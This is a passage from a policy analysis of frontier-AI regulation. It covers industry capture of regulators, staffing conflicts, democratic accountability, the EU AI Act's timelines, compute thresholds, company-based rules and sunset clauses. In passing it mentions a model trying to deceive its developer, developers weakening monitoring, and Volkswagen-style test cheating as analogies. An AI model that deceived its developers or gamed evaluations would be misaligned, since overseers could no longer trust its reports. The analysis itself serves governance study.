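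Agenda-setting is hard to measure because it may leave no trace in a bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that senators and witnesses shared and that favoured the industry. This method can detect influence that a count of amendments would miss. But only one researcher coded the hearings, starting from a theory that power often works by shaping what people think they want, so the study was likely to find some such influence.

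*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news articles about large global AI events. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show which methods companies use, but they miss private conversations and can't easily show whether a method changed a rule.

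In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 written comments to American agencies from 40 consultations about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and attachments, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

Judging by their comments, companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and 64% of the research they cited from their own organisations had not been peer reviewed.

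Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture AI policy through comments alone. A company may cite few sources in its comments because its best evidence is its own unpublished test results, or because its executives can talk to ministers. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may also leave formal arguments to these associations. Citations do not measure influence, and the paper reports earlier work by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

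These findings are compatible with Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which agenda-setting and advocacy came up more often than information. They suggest that a regulator should worry more about who proposed the options under discussion than about how long companies' submissions are. It could disclose its meetings with developers and pay outside researchers to respond to consultations.

### Can a technical regulator avoid industry staff?

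A common reply to worries about hiring from industry is that the regulator has no choice, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. Officials without that experience may believe whatever a company tells them, so refusing to hire people who have it could make the regulator more dependent on companies for information.

Regulators need to hire people from the developers they oversee, but they also need rules for those hires. Suppose 18 of a regulator's 36 evaluators came from six developers, three from each. A ban on former employees would exclude half the team. A rule that nobody works on a former employer's models would leave 33 evaluators available for a case involving any one of those developers. The evaluators would also have to sell their shares in AI developers, because someone who owns part of one developer can profit when the regulator restricts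 a competitor.

The rule works less well for the person in charge. A director who had worked for Anthropic would have to hand every Anthropic case to a deputy, and rivals might still suspect bias in their own cases. If the Washington Post's account of Burns's removal is right, the White House had a legitimate question, but it could have settled it by publishing conditions before he started. Removing him afterwards gave other candidates from the industry a reason to stay away.

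Staff members' future jobs are harder to police than their past ones, and evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of such jobs makes staff more lenient. A study of American patent examiners found that they granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. Like patent examiners, AI evaluators make technical judgements that outsiders find difficult to check.

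A paid waiting period before departing evaluators can join a developer would reduce the temptation. If six evaluators left each year and the regulator paid each $200,000 to wait 12 months, the policy would cost $1.2 million a year. That is more than a tenth of the American centre's current budget but a small sum for a properly funded regulator. A longer ban might discourage good people from joining the regulator. Having two evaluators from different backgrounds sign each report would also help, because a company would have to win over both.

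### Independence and democratic accountability

The best argument against independence is that regulating frontier AI involves political choices. Suspending a model that millions of people use might prevent an attack but also delay medical research and put people out of work, and the evaluators weighing those outcomes are unelected. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and fire. The majority added that an agency protected from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes the group's similar argument that accountability requires the power to remove officials.

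Critics dispute the Court's account of the history. The three dissenting justices argued that the majority had unsettled more than a century of law and practice, and The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses the majority of selecting evidence to fit its conclusion.

The accountability argument is weaker in practice because voters judge a president on hundreds of issues at once. They also can't punish a president for hiding information they don't know exists, such as a suppressed safety report, and a second-term president won't face them again.

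A reasonable compromise is to protect the regulator's findings and let elected leaders make the largest decisions. Whether a model can help someone break into a power grid is a factual question, so the testers should report what they find without needing political approval. A president or minister could then decide to accept the risk against the regulator's advice, but only in writing, with reasons sent to the legislature within a week. In Britain, a senior official who objects to a minister's spending plan can similarly ask for a written direction, which the government normally publishes.

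Such a rule might survive *Slaughter*, because it leaves the president in control. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, though a rule written for one AI regulator would be less general.

The line between findings and decisions is not always clear, because choosing which risks to test first, or what score counts as safe, is partly political. Elected leaders could make those choices publicly each year, as long as they could not change the passing score after seeing a result.

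From January 2027, committees of the new Congress could investigate what happened at the testing centre by demanding the unpublished evaluations and any White House messages about them. The president might claim privilege over some of the messages, but comparing the staff's drafts with the final reports would show whether anyone had changed a finding.

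## Keeping the rules current as the technology changes

A rule about frontier AI can be out of date before anyone can enforce it. The EU began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the European Commission proposed the Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
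|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 2024 | The Act becomes law | 40 |
| August 2025 | GPAI providers' duties begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |

Negotiation took 40 of the 64 months. The other 24 followed because the Act gave GPAI providers a year to prepare, then barred the Commission from penalizing them for another year. A legislature can shorten this 24-month delay by setting earlier dates, if its regulator will have the staff to meet them.

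### Comparing the delay with AI progress

An agency can write rules faster than a legislature can pass a law. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days. To see how much could change in that time, compare it with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months. Since 180 days is about 5.9 months, the horizon would grow during one rulemaking by a factor of

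2^(5.9 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8.

If the best model could complete ten-hour tasks when the president signed the bill, its successor would be able to complete 28-hour tasks by the time the rules came out. This projection depends on which years you use to measure the growth rate. In METR's figures for 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
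|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 180 days | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Two years | 64-fold | 11-fold |

The lower rows are extrapolations from the trend, which may not continue. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

A 2.8-fold increase in the time horizon over 180 days doesn't imply an equal increase in risk. The tasks are mostly software work, so the horizon doesn't measure whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, how well its safeguards resist attack, or whether it tries to deceive its developer. But the horizon is relevant to some risks, because a model that works alone for longer takes more steps that no person has checked. An attacker can also try again after a failure, so a 50% success rate is more useful to a criminal than to a business. At that rate, three independent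 attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time.

Some rules become outdated much faster than others. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours works as well for a model that can complete 28-hour tasks as for one that can complete ten-hour tasks, but a required test made up of eight-hour tasks would soon be too easy for every new model.

### Rules and principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A rule prescribes a particular behaviour, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out how to meet it. For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to follow a named protocol when they test for dangerous abilities, while a principle might require only that a model be safe and secure. Most requirements fall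 somewhere between the two.

With a rule, a company knows in advance what it must do, and an official can check fairly cheaply whether it did. But whoever writes the rule has to know what good behaviour looks like, and companies may do only what the rule requires. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A principle lasts longer and lets companies invent better safeguards, but it costs more to enforce and gives officials discretion that they can use unfairly.

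Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, provided that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply and governments urgently build up their own expertise. If a legislature adopted the principles without these conditions, the result would be close to self-regulation, with each developer deciding what "safe" means.

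The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. The most doubtful is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible for an agency with 150 evaluators, but one with 36 may find it easier to enforce a crude rule than to argue with a developer about whether its testing was adequate. The authors accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules.

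History doesn't settle which way a regime should move. American nuclear regulation, as the paper notes, began with detailed rules and moved towards principles. Frontier AI law probably needs both from the start, divided according to how quickly each requirement would age:

| Duty | Form that seems to fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents by a deadline | Rule | Anyone can check a date, and the duty ages slowly |
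| Name a responsible executive | Rule | Compliance is obvious |
| Protect model weights from theft | Rule for the minimum, principle above it | Basic security is well understood, but attackers improve |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Principle, plus a protocol that officials revise often | A particular test may last only months |
| Decide whether a model is safe enough | Principle, with specific conditions added as evidence grows | Nobody can yet write a complete list |

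### Ways to change the details

The EU sets broad duties and lets officials revise the details. The FRONTIER Act relies on regulations and private verifiers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds a regular cycle of new standards and an end date for the whole law.

| Means | Who decides | How fast | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
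| Code of practice (EU) | Outside experts draft it and the Commission approves it | A little over nine months for the first GPAI code | Companies refuse to sign, or leave when it becomes stricter |
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | The Commission never adopts one |
| Threshold change (FRONTIER Act) | The Under Secretary | At least 180 days after the final rule appears | The threshold can only go up |
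| Scheduled review (FRONTIER Act) | The Under Secretary | Every year for rules on safety frameworks, every two years for thresholds | Officials review the rule and leave it alone |
| Supplemental report (FRONTIER Act) | The developer's IVO | Within seven days of the IVO's finding | The IVO misses the change, or fears losing its client |
| Sunset clause (blueprint) | Congress | Nine years | Congress fails to renew a law that works |

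The Commission can replace an outdated part of the GPAI code without asking the Parliament to amend the Act. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025, but the experts drafting it finished on 10 July, ten weeks late.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has the legal duty. The same is true of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Help Net Security. But because signing is voluntary, the Commission has a reason to avoid revisions that would drive away a large developer. The code may therefore end up only as strict as the most reluctant large developer will accept.

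A delegated act is a rule the European Commission makes under a power granted by the legislature. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the computation thresholds by delegated act and expressly mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware. California's SB 53 only requires officials to reassess its definitions every year, so changing them would still require a new law.

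Scheduled reviews required by statute can easily become a formality. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to publish the reasons for each decision about the thresholds, including a decision to leave them unchanged. The bill doesn't require this for her yearly review of the rules on safety frameworks, even though those rules will probably go out of date sooner than the thresholds. Congress could extend the publication requirement to that review by adding one sentence.

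The bill's quickest adjustment bypasses rulemaking. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that a model's new abilities or other changes have made the IVO's earlier approval wrong. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, the IVO has another seven to judge the answer, and both documents reach the Under Secretary within 21 days. An IVO must also explain in its licence application how its methods will keep up with the technology, and it loses the licence if they become obsolete. All of this applies only to very large developers, so a company below that tier could go on following an outdated rule until officials noticed.

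### A threshold that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. But the bill also requires her to set each threshold at the level that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

Those instructions conflict, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030. The law would not cover its developer, and the Under Secretary could not change that unless Congress amended the law.

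Several arguments support the restriction. The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies, including some well behind the frontier. Raising it lets a small agency focus on the few that matter most. Start-ups also reasonably fear a regulator that can extend its own reach. And an old model's abilities become less dangerous if banks and hospitals have had several years to defend against them. This last argument works for many cyberattacks, since companies can repair their software, but much less well for biological weapons, because people remain vulnerable to new pathogens even as AI gets cheaper.

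A compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the computation threshold to a minimum fixed in the statute, say 10²⁵ operations, and only for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on training. Universities and small firms would stay exempt. Congress should grant this power explicitly, because a court might not infer it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the major questions doctrine, under which American judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance.

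The Center for Data Innovation would replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous abilities, which the federal testing centre would develop with industry and keep up to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants to adopt such a definition eventually. For now, its blueprint uses 10²⁶ operations plus $100 million of training costs in the past year. It has no revenue condition, so it would cover a rich research company that sells nothing.

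### Regulating companies instead of models

Changing the computation threshold may not be enough if training computation itself becomes a poor guide to a model's abilities. For several years developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because they could track who was buying the chips and energy, and could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the size of its training run.

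In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind also do better when they get more computing time for each question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that time.

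Even counting the training computation is harder than it sounds. A developer may use one model to generate practice material for another, and the law would have to say whether that work counts. It would also have to say whether the repeated part of a run counts twice if the run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Regulators would have to decide what to do if a covered model designed a more efficient successor that needed less computation than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but two states could easily answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to argue for whichever answer exempted them.

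They would therefore regulate the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator could then look at everything risky the company does, including how it guards secret algorithms and checks new staff, neither of which is a property of any model.

A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. A safe bank account can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the bank. A frontier model on a company's servers is more like the bank account, because the developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or weaken its monitoring at any time.

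#### Models that change after release

A law that applies to each new model has to define "new". The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that definition to the Under Secretary. Suppose a developer makes 50 small updates in a year and each improves the model's performance on some dangerous task by 1%. No single update looks important, but together they improve performance by 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64).

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to increase them substantially. This duty would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model, so it fits gradual change much better than approval at release. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing and would write a duty to revise testing methods into a standards body's charter.

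#### Models used only inside the company

Company-based regulation also fits internal use better, because it doesn't depend on a model being released. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, including how much computation goes to work that AI does on its own and how much of the output a person checks. If the automation changed significantly between reports, the company would have four business days to report the change.

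Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through a year under these rules. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Federal evaluators then have 30 days to test the model, and Unicorn may go ahead if they find no problems. The regulator later turns one lesson from that test into a minimum standard for all developers, who get 60 days to revise their frameworks.

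The story is fiction, so it shows how the parts fit together but not whether they would work. It also makes the update look too easy, because the new standards take effect as soon as the regulator issues them, whereas normal American rulemaking takes months. Congress would need to write a faster procedure into the statute, perhaps by letting an urgent standard apply for six months while the regulator collects comments.

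#### What company-based rules miss

A company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that any trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing if the statute defines an affiliate properly.

Cheap copies are a harder problem. If the cost of reaching a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years. Many companies could then build one without coming under the law. The authors admit they have no very good answer and suggest that society would have to invest heavily in defences.

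Models with published weights are another gap, because supervising the original developer achieves little once the weights are public. Checking these models before publication still makes sense, regardless of how much the developer spends each year.

A sensible law would attach most duties to the company and a few to particular models, mainly at the point where a mistake becomes irreversible. The FRONTIER Act already combines a computation threshold with duties that cover the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a possible intermediate step. They are more cautious about using dangerous abilities as the trigger for the whole law, because a company has a reason not to look for such abilities if finding one would bring new duties.

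### Flexibility can weaken the rules

Any power to update a rule can also be used to soften it. In 2026, for example, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's most important duties through an ordinary legislative amendment.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
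| The same duties for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The last row shows that the same package also made the law stricter. The postponement took only about eight months from proposal to law, a fifth of the time the original Act took. Agreeing to move a date is much easier than agreeing on what companies should do, especially when the old date is only weeks away.

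The GPAI dates may have survived because their details were ready. Companies were already following the GPAI code, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which the Commission gave as a reason for delaying those rules. If this explanation is right, finishing the detailed guidance on time is one of the best ways to protect a broad duty from delay. A less flattering explanation is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, whereas the strictest GPAI duties fall on a handful of mostly American companies. The dates alone can't show which mattered more.

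Developers can also soften rules where the law lets them write their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or found a way around them in the past two years. The group has an interest in making this claim because it campaigns for binding standards, but Anthropic's decision to drop a central commitment in February 2026 is a clear example of such a retreat.

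Its blueprint responds with a minimum standard for covered companies that the regulator could raise but not lower. The regulator could add new kinds of risk to the list, but only Congress could remove one. This is almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, since that bill lets an official reduce the number of companies it covers.

A rule against ever lowering safety standards protects the public when a regulator is under political pressure, but it can also preserve mistakes. Suppose the regulator adds one test in each of five cycles, each test takes 200 hours per model, and two of them later prove worthless. If the regulator couldn't drop those two, every review would waste 400 hours. The blueprint lets technical requirements change as long as the margin of safety doesn't shrink, but nobody can yet measure that margin precisely. A workable version would let the regulator drop a test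 only after publishing evidence that its replacement catches at least as many known problems.

### Does a sunset clause force revision?

Under the blueprint, the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Each part would be reviewed in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office would examine every part before the nine years ended. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

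The nine-year sunset clause is meant to make Congress ask whether the regulator should exist at all, not to keep technical rules current, for which nine years is far too long. That question is fair for an agency designed around guesses. An expiry date can also make a bill easier to pass, because doubtful legislators are agreeing only to an experiment.

The drawback of a sunset clause is that it makes a law easier for opponents to end. They normally need 60 senators to end debate on repealing a permanent law, but only 41 to block a renewal. They can also delay the renewal until the law expires. A law signed in mid-2027 with a nine-year sunset would expire in mid-2036, during a presidential campaign, when Congress finds it hard to pass anything.

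Two American programmes that needed Congress to renew them had different outcomes. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines, under a law that expires about every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, with changes to its terms. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal security programme for chemical plants, but the programme lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to passing the extension quickly and the Senate left for its summer break.

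The likely difference is what companies stood to lose. Drug reviews would slow down without the fees, so the industry lobbies for renewal, whereas chemical companies could carry on without the security programme. Two cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a sunset clause forces revision when the regulated companies need the law to continue, and otherwise lets opponents wait for the law to expire.

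The treatment of state law could give frontier AI developers a good reason to want a federal law renewed. Under the blueprint, a developer that meets a federal duty has also met any state duty that covers the same conduct and is no stricter. If the federal law expired, the developer would again have to satisfy each state separately. But if Congress added an expiry date to the FRONTIER Act's duties and not to its ban on state laws, developers would gain by letting the duties expire, because the ban would remain.

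The EU's model is gentler. The Commission's power to change the AI Act by delegated act lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the member states object. Legislators get a regular chance to take the power back, but it doesn't lapse if they fail to act.

Congress could set hard expiry dates for the requirements that become outdated fastest. A required test protocol might expire after 18 months unless the regulator renewed or replaced it, while the duties to report incidents, admit inspectors and manage catastrophic risk stayed in force. If the regulator missed the deadline, developers would no longer have to follow that protocol, but they would still have to show that their testing was adequate.
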